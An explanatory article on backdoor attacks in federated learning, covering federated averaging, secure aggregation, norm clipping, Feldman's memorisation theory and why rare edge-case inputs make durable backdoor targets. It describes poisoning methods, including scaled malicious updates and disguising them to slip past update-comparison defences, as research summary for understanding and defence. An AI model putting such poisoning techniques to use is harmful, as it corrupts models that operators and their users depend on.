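# Backdoor attacks that exploit the memorisation of rare training examples

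## Federated learning and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but produces the output the attacker wants on inputs the attacker has chosen. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted one in an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including aeroplanes and trucks. The classifier still recognised aircraft in general, but it labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks because a participant in its training had supplied pictures of them with the label "truck". The standard photographs for training and testing this kind of classifier include no Southwest planes, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the fault.

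The participant could do this because the classifier was trained by federated learning, in which many participants compute updates to one shared model using data they keep to themselves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones would be very useful for training, but many would rather not upload it. By 2020, according to Wang and colleagues, the applications included text prediction, speech recognition, face recognition for unlocking devices, and models that health organisations train together. Participants are called clients, and a client can be a phone or a hospital.

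Keeping the data private also means that nobody checks it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which started research on backdoors in this setting, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an operator with millions of clients cannot ensure that all of them are honest. Malware on a single phone can give an attacker control of a client. Training also continues after the model is deployed, so an attacker can still join at that stage.

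### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, and the standard recipe for a round, federated averaging, has four steps:

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights) written $w$.
2. Each selected client trains the model on its own data. It starts from $w$, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors on that data, and ends with its own version, $w_i$.
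3. Each client sends back its update, the difference $w_i - w$.
4. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the model.

In symbols, with $S$ for the selected clients, $n_i$ for the number of training examples on client $i$, and $n_S$ for the total over all selected clients:

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

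Suppose a toy model has two weights, currently (1.00, 2.00), and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. They train and send the updates (0.4, 0.0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3). The clients count for 10%, 30% and 60% of the average, so their contributions are (0.04, 0.00), (0.06, −0.06) and (−0.06, 0.18). These add up to (0.04, 0.12), and the next model is (1.04, 2.12).

Real systems are much larger. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe a realistic phone deployment as having ten million or more clients, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 taking part in a round. Some versions of the recipe also multiply the average by a constant, the server learning rate, before adding it to the model. In the formula above, that constant is 1.

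Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks doesn't generally give a network that works. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed poorly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it made smaller errors over the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on a shared starting point, since every client in a round starts from the same $w$.

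Clients' data can differ widely, because one person's messages or photographs don't look like another's. Updates from honest clients therefore differ widely too, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

### Backdoors and poisoning

A model has a backdoor when it gives the attacker's answer on inputs the attacker chose and handles all others normally. Untargeted attacks instead try to make the model worse overall, and the operator will eventually notice that accuracy has dropped or stopped improving. A backdoor leaves no such sign, and the operator usually doesn't know which inputs to test.

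Any photograph of a Southwest plane sets off the airline backdoor, whereas some other backdoors require the attacker to add a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to an image when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoors that need no such change semantic backdoors and consider them more dangerous. In their example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Fooling the finished model would require altering hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor planted in training would affect every car that runs the model.

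Researchers judge such an attack by two figures. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model answers correctly, and backdoor accuracy is the share of targeted inputs to which it gives the attacker's answer. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary test photographs right and labels 40 of 50 Southwest planes as trucks, as the attacker intended, its main-task accuracy is 90% and its backdoor accuracy is 80%. The attacker wants both to be high, and usually wants the backdoor to last. Papers differ on how long it has to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a generous standard, counting an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for at least one round, but their own backdoors mostly lasted much longer.

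An attacker who controls a client can corrupt training in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data and lets the normal training procedure run on it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual method, which mixes ordinary examples with mislabelled target examples. In model poisoning, the attacker ignores the procedure and sends whatever update serves the purpose, such as one many times larger than an honest client's, which outweighs the others in the average.

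The extra freedom of model poisoning can greatly reduce the number of compromised clients an attacker needs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants and no limit on updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by model poisoning, and 400 by data poisoning. Data poisoning is still harder to rule out in principle, because the client follows the protocol exactly.

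Attacks also differ in how long they last. A single-shot attack takes place in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% backdoor accuracy this way with one client, again on an undefended system. A continuous attack repeats over many rounds, so small contributions can add up and fresh ones can replace what honest training wears away. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its guide to attacks on machine learning that models forget most of these backdoors unless the compromised clients take part regularly. Experimenters simulate a continuous attack either by having an attacker appear at fixed intervals or by compromising a share of all clients and letting random selection decide when they take part. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions behaved much alike, with the fixed schedule slightly better for the attacker.

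### Secure aggregation

Many federated systems deliberately prevent anyone from inspecting updates as they arrive, because an update can reveal the data behind it. This rules out the obvious defence against backdoors, which is to reject suspicious updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes how an update can leak data in a model that predicts the next word. In common designs, some weights each belong to a single word and change in training only if the user typed that word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed.

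The server needs only the sum of the updates, however. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals this sum to the server without revealing any single update. At its core, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second clients agree on 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 88. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58. The second sends 7 − 40 + 88 = 55. The third sends 9 − 13 − 88 = −92, which wraps around to 8. Each of these numbers looks random to the server, but their sum is 121, which wraps around to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9.

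A real client does this for every weight of the model, after rounding its update to whole numbers within a known range. To allow a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and submits both the product and the number. The server then divides the total of the products by the total number of examples.

If a client's phone loses its connection, its masks remain in the sum with nothing to cancel them. Clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute these to each other beforehand, so that enough surviving clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. However, a server could declare a slow client lost, collect the shares and unmask the client's update when it arrives. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask to its update, and honest clients help remove only one of the two masks for any given client.

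Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, proved the full protocol secure even when some clients drop out. With about a thousand clients and a million weights, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) still applies the same cancelling masks, to models trained on recordings of brain activity.

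Defending against backdoors is much harder when the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. The server cannot by itself apply robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule, such as the median, that outliers affect less than they affect an average. For example, the values 1, 2 and 30 have the same sum as 10, 11 and 12, but their medians are 2 and 11. A server that holds only the sum, 33, cannot work out the median or detect that 30 is far from the other two values. In principle the clients could compute such a rule jointly under encryption, but Lycklama and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive because this requires general-purpose secure computation among all clients. The server also cannot trace a bad update to its sender. It can still test the averaged model, add random noise to it, and require every client to keep its update small.

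Switching off secure aggregation would still leave problems. Wang and colleagues point out that an operator who sorts updates into good and bad may violate clients' privacy and may treat people with unusual data unfairly.

### The norm of an update, and clipping

The size of an update is its norm, the length of the update as a vector. The usual version, the $L_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

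$$\|\Delta w\|_2 = \sqrt{\Delta w_1^2 + \Delta w_2^2 + \dots}$$

Some systems use the $L_\infty$ norm instead, which is the largest single entry, ignoring signs. A norm bound is an upper limit $M$ on this length. The server can reject longer updates, or it can clip them, which means shrinking them to length $M$ without changing their direction. Sun and colleagues write clipping as

$$\Delta w \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta w}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta w\|_2 / M)}$$

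If the update is shorter than $M$, the denominator is 1 and clipping leaves the update unchanged. Rejecting updates longer than $M$ is equivalent to clipping them, on the assumption that the attacker knows $M$ and never sends an update that exceeds it.

In the three-client example, suppose an attacker controls the first client and sends (3, 4) instead of (0.4, 0.0). This update has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5, while the other two have norms of about 0.28 and 0.32. Without a bound, the model moves to (1.30, 2.52), far from the honest result of (1.04, 2.12), even though the attacker has only a tenth of the weight in the average. With a bound of 0.5, clipping divides the attacker's update by 10, which gives (0.3, 0.4), and the model moves to (1.03, 2.16). Clipping doesn't change the two honest updates because their norms are already below the bound.

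Under secure aggregation the server cannot clip the updates, and a malicious client can ignore a request to clip its own. But the norm is a property of a single update, so a client can prove that its update is within the bound without anyone comparing clients. The client does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. In 2019 Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem. Lycklama and colleagues then built a system in which each client attaches a proof that its masked update is within the bound, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

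Later systems have reduced the overhead. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three exchanges of messages for each sum, however many clients take part, while the best comparable earlier system needed 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. It guarantees that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range, as long as the server follows the protocol and the share of malicious clients stays small. The proofs still take clients computing time, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) says designers keep the proven statements simple for that reason.

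A server can enforce a norm bound, which limits the size of updates, even on updates it never sees. Researchers have disagreed about how well this protects against backdoors. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits, a tight enough bound stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A year later, Wang and colleagues got backdoors like the airline one past the same defence. NIST says that clipping can help to some extent but usually reduces accuracy and is not a complete remedy. One clear difference between the two sets of experiments is their targets. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, while Wang and colleagues mostly targeted inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, and neural networks tend to memorise such rare examples.

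## Why models memorise rare examples

A model has memorised a training example if it answers that example correctly only because the example was in its training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a score. Train a model many times on a dataset $S$, then many times on the same dataset without example $i$, and compare how often the resulting models give the input $x_i$ the label $y_i$ that it carries in the dataset:

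$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $h$ is a model it produces, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. The score compares probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so two runs on the same data give different models. A score near 0 means that training on the example makes little difference to whether the model gets it right, while a score near 1 means that the model gets it right only if it trained on it. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score passes a threshold such as 0.5.

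Suppose someone trains a classifier of aircraft and trucks 100 times with a certain photograph and 100 times without it, and does the same for two other photographs. The counts below are invented:

| Photograph and its label in the dataset | Models giving that label after training with it | Models giving that label after training without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on a runway, "aeroplane" | 99 | 98 | 0.01 |
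| Biplane seen from below, "aeroplane" | 96 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Fire engine, wrongly labelled "aeroplane" | 93 | 1 | 0.92 |

The fire engine gets the highest score even though its label is false, because the formula compares the model's answer with the label in the dataset rather than the true one. The score also depends on the rest of the dataset. If the dataset contained a second photograph of the same biplane, most models would classify the first one correctly without training on it, and its score would fall close to 0.

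Feldman proved that a model's average memorisation score over its training set equals, in expectation and up to a negligible difference, its accuracy on the training examples minus its accuracy on new ones. A classifier that fits all its training images and gets 76% of new images right therefore has an average score of about 0.24. When Feldman wrote, image and text classifiers typically fitted 95 to 100% of their training examples but often got only 50 to 80% of test examples right, so they must have memorised a great deal. A classifier with 95% accuracy on new inputs can have an average score of at most about 0.05, so it can have heavily memorised only a small share of its training examples.

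### The long-tail argument

Textbook learning theory treats memorisation as a fault. Fitting a mislabelled or very odd example makes a model more complex and does nothing for its accuracy on new inputs, so a well-tuned training algorithm should leave such examples wrong. In practice the most accurate classifiers fit nearly all of them. Other researchers had shown that fitting everything can be harmless, but for the problems they studied, methods that did not fit everything did just as well. Feldman wanted to explain why fitting everything would actually help, and his argument has four premises:

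1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and very many rare. The class "bird" covers numerous species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Where people have annotated such finer groups, the group sizes do fall away in a long tail.
2. The training algorithm has no advance information about how common any particular subpopulation is, and it often cannot label a subpopulation accurately until it has at least one example from it.
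3. In a long-tailed dataset of $n$ examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of them make up roughly $1/n$ of all data, so more of their members will turn up among new inputs. Others are outliers, so rare that another may never appear.
4. A single example does not reveal whether it comes from a subpopulation of frequency $1/n$ or from an outlier.

Fitting the only training example from a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$ improves accuracy on that whole subpopulation, while fitting an outlier gains almost nothing. Because the two look alike, an algorithm has to fit both to get the benefit of the useful examples.

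### What failing to memorise costs

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on leaving single examples unfitted. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is one point that can recur, and it has one correct label. For every training algorithm $A$,

$$\text{err}(A) \;\geq\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples that } A \text{ fails to fit}]$$

where opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

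$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The denominator averages this probability over the possible values of $\alpha$, the numerator averages $\alpha$ times this probability, and the factor $n$ cancels. A model that gets a subpopulation wrong makes an error every time that subpopulation comes up, which adds the subpopulation's frequency to the model's error rate. That frequency is unknown, but its expected value after one sighting is $\tau_1$.

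For a small case, take $n = 1{,}000$ and a mixture that Feldman uses in general form. Half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and half from 500,000 outliers with a frequency of 1 in a million each. A subpopulation of the more common kind appears exactly once with probability 0.37, so about 184 of the 500 do. The outliers supply about 500 more single examples. The expected frequency behind a single example is then

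$$\tau_1 \approx \frac{184 \times 0.001 + 500 \times 0.000001}{684} \approx 0.00027$$

An algorithm that gets all 684 single examples wrong adds 684 × 0.00027 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points, to its error rate. If it could tell the 184 useful ones from the 500 outliers, ignoring the outliers would add only 0.05 points. About 92 of the more common subpopulations appear exactly twice, but an average of only 0.25 outliers do, so a subpopulation that appears twice almost certainly has a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

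The result depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near $1/n$. Suppose the 500 subpopulations are replaced by 50, each with a frequency of 1 in 100. Each now appears about ten times and almost never just once, so almost every example that is the only one from its subpopulation is an outlier, and ignoring all such examples raises the error by only about 0.07 points. Feldman proves more generally that if the gap between the common frequencies and the extremely rare ones is wide enough, leaving these single examples unfitted barely increases the error.

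There is no such gap under Zipf's law, a standard model of long-tailed data in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of examples are the only one of their kind, and that each of these the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. A model that guesses at random among ten equally common classes on these examples gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

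The bound still holds when some labels are wrong, but not fitting an example that is the only one from its subpopulation then adds less error. The added error is proportional to a margin, which is the probability that the example's label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Suppose an annotator replaces one label in five with a random choice among ten classes. A given label is then correct with probability 0.82, and each of the other nine classes has probability 0.02. The margin is 0.80, so not fitting the example still adds 80% as much error as it would with perfect labels. The best policy is therefore to fit every such example, including those with wrong labels. But if a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many other members in the dataset, those members reveal the correct label, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

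This reasoning assumes that wrong labels are uncommon accidents. An attacker breaks that assumption by giving a rare input a false label, and the training data contains few or no similar examples to contradict that label.

### Counting memorised examples

Feldman's model is idealised, and the true subpopulations of a real dataset are unknown. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating how much real networks memorise. Applying the definition of memorisation directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the dataset. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and about 1,200 are not, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the image's memorisation score.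 The same models can be used to score every image.

They used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They also looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, where the training image scored at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

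| Dataset | Memorised training images | Pairs found | Share of test images in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | few | 35 | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36% (score above 0.25) | 1,015 | 8.88% |
| ImageNet | 32% (score of 0.3 or more) | 1,641 | 2.92% |

MNIST has little variety and thousands of examples per digit, so the theory predicts little memorisation. The images with high memorisation scores in the other two datasets were a mix of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors, as the theory also predicts. The percentages are probably somewhat too high for a network trained on the full dataset. The CIFAR-100 models trained on only 70% of the images and reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with about 76% for the full set, so they could correctly label fewer images they hadn't trained on.

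Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Memorised images therefore contribute only modestly more to accuracy than average ones, partly because many are mislabelled or too unusual to help the model classify other images.

Feldman and Zhang paired CIFAR-100 training images with the test images they helped the model classify. Removing the paired training images, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Of these, 774 depended on just one training image, which fits the theory's prediction that a single memorised example raises accuracy on its small subpopulation and has little effect elsewhere. Some pairs result from how people collected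 the photographs. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or shots from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to estimate memorisation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on subsets. By this method only 38 images counted as memorised, instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image and placed the unusual ones close to ordinary members of their class, so the last layer could classify them without memorising them. Most memorisation therefore happens in the layers before the last one.

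The same effect appears in text, though less strongly. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ranked training examples with an approximation of the score that needs less computation. On a set of 6,920 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, removing the 30% most memorised lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The most memorised sentences tended to mix praise with complaint. In the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% across all negative sentences.

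### Overfitting and verbatim recall

People often use "memorisation" to mean overfitting. In the survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) describe overfitting as the point in training where performance on unseen data starts to get worse after improving. They argue that memorisation cannot be the same thing, since memorising certain examples improves performance on unseen data. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often measure overfitting by the gap between training and test accuracy, which equals the average memorisation score. But a wide gap does not show that the model would do better on new inputs if it memorised less.

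The other kind of memorisation is verbatim recall. Usynin and colleagues note that generative models, which produce text or images, often reproduce training examples almost word for word or pixel for pixel. Feldman's score concerns only the label. A classifier can memorise that one odd photograph is an aeroplane without being able to reproduce any of the photograph. However, *Datamodels* (2022) summarises a proof by Brown and colleagues that, for certain natural kinds of data, a model must memorise a large fraction of the data, including parts irrelevant to the task, to get close to the best possible accuracy. For backdoors in classifiers, the label matters most because the attacker only wants a particular input to get a particular answer.

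### Could training avoid memorisation?

Feldman's bound relies on the strong simplifying assumptions that subpopulations do not overlap and that all members of a subpopulation have the same label. In the basic version, each subpopulation is a single point that recurs exactly. The basic bound would be uninformative for real photographs because they rarely recur. Altering a model to misclassify only its exact training images would not change its accuracy on new images.

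To deal with this, Feldman assumes that the label a model gives to a training example tends to be the label it gives to the rest of that example's subpopulation, which he calls coupling. The weaker the coupling, the less accuracy a model loses on new data by not fitting an example. He shows that coupling holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example, if subpopulations form tight clusters, and for some linear classifiers, if subpopulations are distinct enough. For deep networks he argues by analogy, because their last layers behave somewhat like both. The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are more direct evidence of coupling in deep networks, at least for several hundred small groups of images.

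The theory also requires labels that cannot be inferred from the rest of the dataset. A better algorithm might infer from related images that a biplane seen from below is an aeroplane, and so fit that photograph without memorising it. A memorisation score therefore depends on the dataset and the training algorithm as well as the example. Feldman and Zhang compared four network designs on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorised similar sets of images, with variations that tracked their differences in accuracy. Their networks were less accurate than the state of the art even in 2020, because they had to train thousands of them, and more accurate networks should memorise less.

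A more direct challenge came from Arpit and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that some forms of regularisation (ways of discouraging a network from becoming too complex) reduced its ability to fit random labels while barely affecting its accuracy on true ones. They concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that almost all of their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so by his definition they were still memorising many labels. Only two of the techniques left a noticeable share of the training data unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels. The experiment shows that a network can lose some of its ability to fit random labels with little loss of accuracy, but it does not show that a network can stop memorising rare examples and remain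 accurate.

An algorithm can limit memorisation if its designers accept lower accuracy. Differential privacy does this by capping every example's memorisation score, and the resulting loss of accuracy fits the theory. Feldman calculated that in a Zipf-distributed problem with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations, capping the score at 0.5 would add about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. If a large group and a small group with these numbers of examples share one dataset, the same cap increases the small group's error by more than twice as much.

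In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) question whether a model must memorise noise in order to memorise useful rare examples. They argue that current frameworks treat classes with few examples, unusual but valid examples within a class, and noise as a single long tail. A method that suppresses memorisation of noise then also discards the unusual examples that a model needs to treat rare cases fairly. They cite earlier work suggesting that valid rare examples differ measurably from outliers, such as in how much separately trained models disagree about them. If such a test worked reliably on single examples, a model could skip the noise and keep the rest, which would weaken Feldman's fourth premise. Li and colleagues propose this as a research direction and do not demonstrate a method. Feldman's premise holds in his model,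 where examples have no features to inspect, but it may not hold for real photographs.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score in effect measures generalisation, because it tests whether a model can classify an example it has not seen. The paper proposes instead to attach random labels to the training examples and measure how well a network predicts them. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman's. The objection is correct for a network that fits all its training data, because the first term of the formula is then 1 for every example, and the score is the chance that the network gets the example wrong without having trained on it. But this does little to weaken the long-tail theory, which is about exactly those examples that the rest of the data cannot predict. The new measure captures how much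 arbitrary information a network can store.

Researchers still use Feldman's score, but they take shortcuts in computing it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models in scientific fields, computes it only for the hardest 5% of training examples, assuming that memorisation hardly varies among the other 95%. On a dataset like CIFAR-100, where more than a third of the images had scores above 0.25, this shortcut would miss most of the memorised images.

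### Rare features in new combinations

In the long-tail theory, memorising an example helps only with new inputs that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found that it can also help with inputs unlike anything in the training set, if the model can combine what it has memorised.

Their theorem concerns linear models, which add up a contribution from each feature of the input. Most features are rare, and most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The common features appear often enough for the model to learn their contributions accurately, so the contribution of a rare feature follows by subtraction. Suppose the model has learned that common features A and B contribute 2 and 3. The only training example with the rare feature R also contains A and B, and its output is 9, so R must contribute 4. If another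 example shows that the rare feature Q contributes 1, the model can correctly give 5 for an input that contains R and Q, even though no training example contains both. If the training outputs are noisy, the error on such combinations grows with the noise and with the number of rare features combined.

Zhou and colleagues then tested small neural networks on a task where the input is three images, each standing for a digit, and the answer is the sum of the digits. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a different value from 0 to 9 and used in only one training example. The test inputs contained two of these characters. A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.18. Training it with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept it from fitting the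 training data fully, raised the loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images together from the first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay.

Such strong weight decay may harm a network in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The test also reused the same ten character images from training rather than new drawings. It therefore shows that networks can recombine memorised images, which is a narrower ability than recognising new members of a rare group.

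Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can also hurt such combinations, for instance when a training example with a rare feature is mislabelled. In the linear example, if the one training example with R had the false output 29 instead of 9, the model would learn that R contributes 24, and its answer for every later input containing R would be 20 too high.

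## Why rare inputs make easy backdoor targets

A false label does lasting damage when the training data holds little else like the mislabelled example, so an attacker who wants a durable backdoor has reason to aim at rare inputs. Wang and colleagues define such targets as follows. Let $P_X$ be the distribution of the inputs that the model is meant to handle. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ is a $p$-edge-case set if, for some small $p > 0$,

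$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

The definition puts no condition on the labels $y$, so the attacker can choose them freely. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$, meaning inputs that never occur in the task, because earlier work found them easier to detect than rare ones.

The definition doesn't specify how small $p$ has to be, or which distribution it is measured on. Besides the Southwest planes, Wang and colleagues collected handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records, photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos. None of these appear in the models' training datasets, so their frequency there is zero. Wang and colleagues still count them as ordinary members of the task that the datasets happen to lack, because a seven from a church record, for example, should still be classified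 as a seven.

The true probability of a particular image is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a trained model's internal features. They feed ordinary examples through the network and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises each input just before the network picks a class. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, with one bell-shaped cluster for each class. The mixture gives a density for any new input, and a low density means the input is probably rare.

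Suppose the layer produces a single number, the 1s cluster around 2 and the 7s around 6, and both clusters are equally common with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary 7 at 6.2 has a density of about 0.37. An odd-looking 7 at 4.5 has a density of about 0.004, which is about 80 times lower. With a real digit classifier, the church-record digits had much lower densities than the standard test digits. However, the estimate depends on the model that supplies the features, and an input can also have a low density because it is ambiguous between two classes or doesn't belong to the task.

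### Four kinds of target

Frequency is one way to sort backdoor targets. The other is whether the attacker takes the input as it is or alters it.

| Kind of target | Example | What honest clients hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | Ordinary handwritten 7s, labelled "1" | Many similar inputs with the correct label |
| Tail | Southwest planes, labelled "truck" | Few or no similar inputs |
| Out-of-distribution | Handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles | No similar inputs, and no label would be correct |
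| Artificially marked | Ordinary 7s with a small pixel pattern added | Many similar inputs without the mark, none with it |

The difference between prototypical and tail targets is one of degree. Lycklama and colleagues treat green cars as prototypical, although green cars are a minority of all cars. When the researchers planted backdoors in a single round, with no limit on the size of the update, honest training removed the one on prototypical targets almost completely within a few rounds, while the one on European-style 7s lasted at least 200 rounds. They also used images of random noise as targets, an extreme case of rare inputs, and the model gave the attacker's answer on all of them for many rounds. They concluded that a backdoor lasts longer the further its targets lie from honest clients' data.

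Adding an artificial mark to common inputs tests whether rarity or some natural oddity of the input makes a backdoor easy. Lycklama and colleagues ran a continuous attack on prototypical targets while the server enforced a norm bound, and backdoor accuracy stayed below 10%. When they added a pixel pattern to the same kind of inputs and repeated the attack, they report that accuracy improved by more than 85% on digits and by 25% on photographs (presumably percentage points, given the low starting level). They attribute this to the pattern moving common inputs into a new subpopulation where the only training examples come from the attacker.

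The digit result supports this well. The gain on photographs was much smaller, so adding a mark does not always make a common input equivalent to a naturally rare one.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, proposed targeting out-of-distribution inputs, which lie beyond the tail. In their example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier reacts to trees or house numbers beside the road. In their main experiments, the attacker taught a classifier of animals and vehicles to assign handwritten digits to one of its classes. They argue that such inputs make better targets than tail inputs because a model that generalises well may classify a rare aeroplane correctly without having seen a similar one, whereas a handwritten digit has no correct class for the model to generalise to.

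This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who left such inputs out because they are easier to detect. The evidence partly supports both views. In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious clients' updates differed so much from honest ones that two defences which compare updates accepted only about 5% of the malicious ones. When Xu and colleagues had the malicious clients keep their models close to an honestly trained one, the same defences accepted more than 60%. With 4 of 20 clients malicious and no defence, this disguised attack reached 99% backdoor accuracy, and main-task accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 91.9% without an attack. But even the disguised updates left a trace that Xu and colleagues used to build a detector.

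The remark by Wang and colleagues is about recognising unusual inputs, but a federated server never sees the inputs that clients train on and can only look for their effects on the updates. Out-of-distribution inputs therefore help a defender less in federated learning than they would if the server held the data.

### Why a false answer leaves the rest alone

Teaching a model a false answer for one input can easily spoil its answers to others, because all inputs share the same weights. This happens when the target input is common, and honest clients also keep supplying correctly labelled examples of it that undo the change.

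Wang and colleagues measured how much this correction matters by dividing the rare examples between the attacker, who mislabelled them, and some honest clients, who labelled them correctly. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of the examples. In all five tasks, which covered images and text, the backdoor got weaker as honest clients held more of them. In the next-word prediction task, which had 80,000 clients, the honest data contained the correct version of the attacker's sentence 40,000 or 72,000 times. Wang and colleagues believe that honest training erases the backdoor when it includes the targeted inputs. But the attack was still relatively strong with an even split, so a few honest holders of rare data do not give much protection.

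Rare inputs are also easy targets because some of a network's weights may affect only those inputs. The tweet classifier in these experiments stores a separate list of 200 weights for each of the 135,071 words in its vocabulary. If a film director's name is one of those words, its 200 weights affect only the tweets that mention him. An attacker can change how the model responds to the name without changing the weights for any other word.

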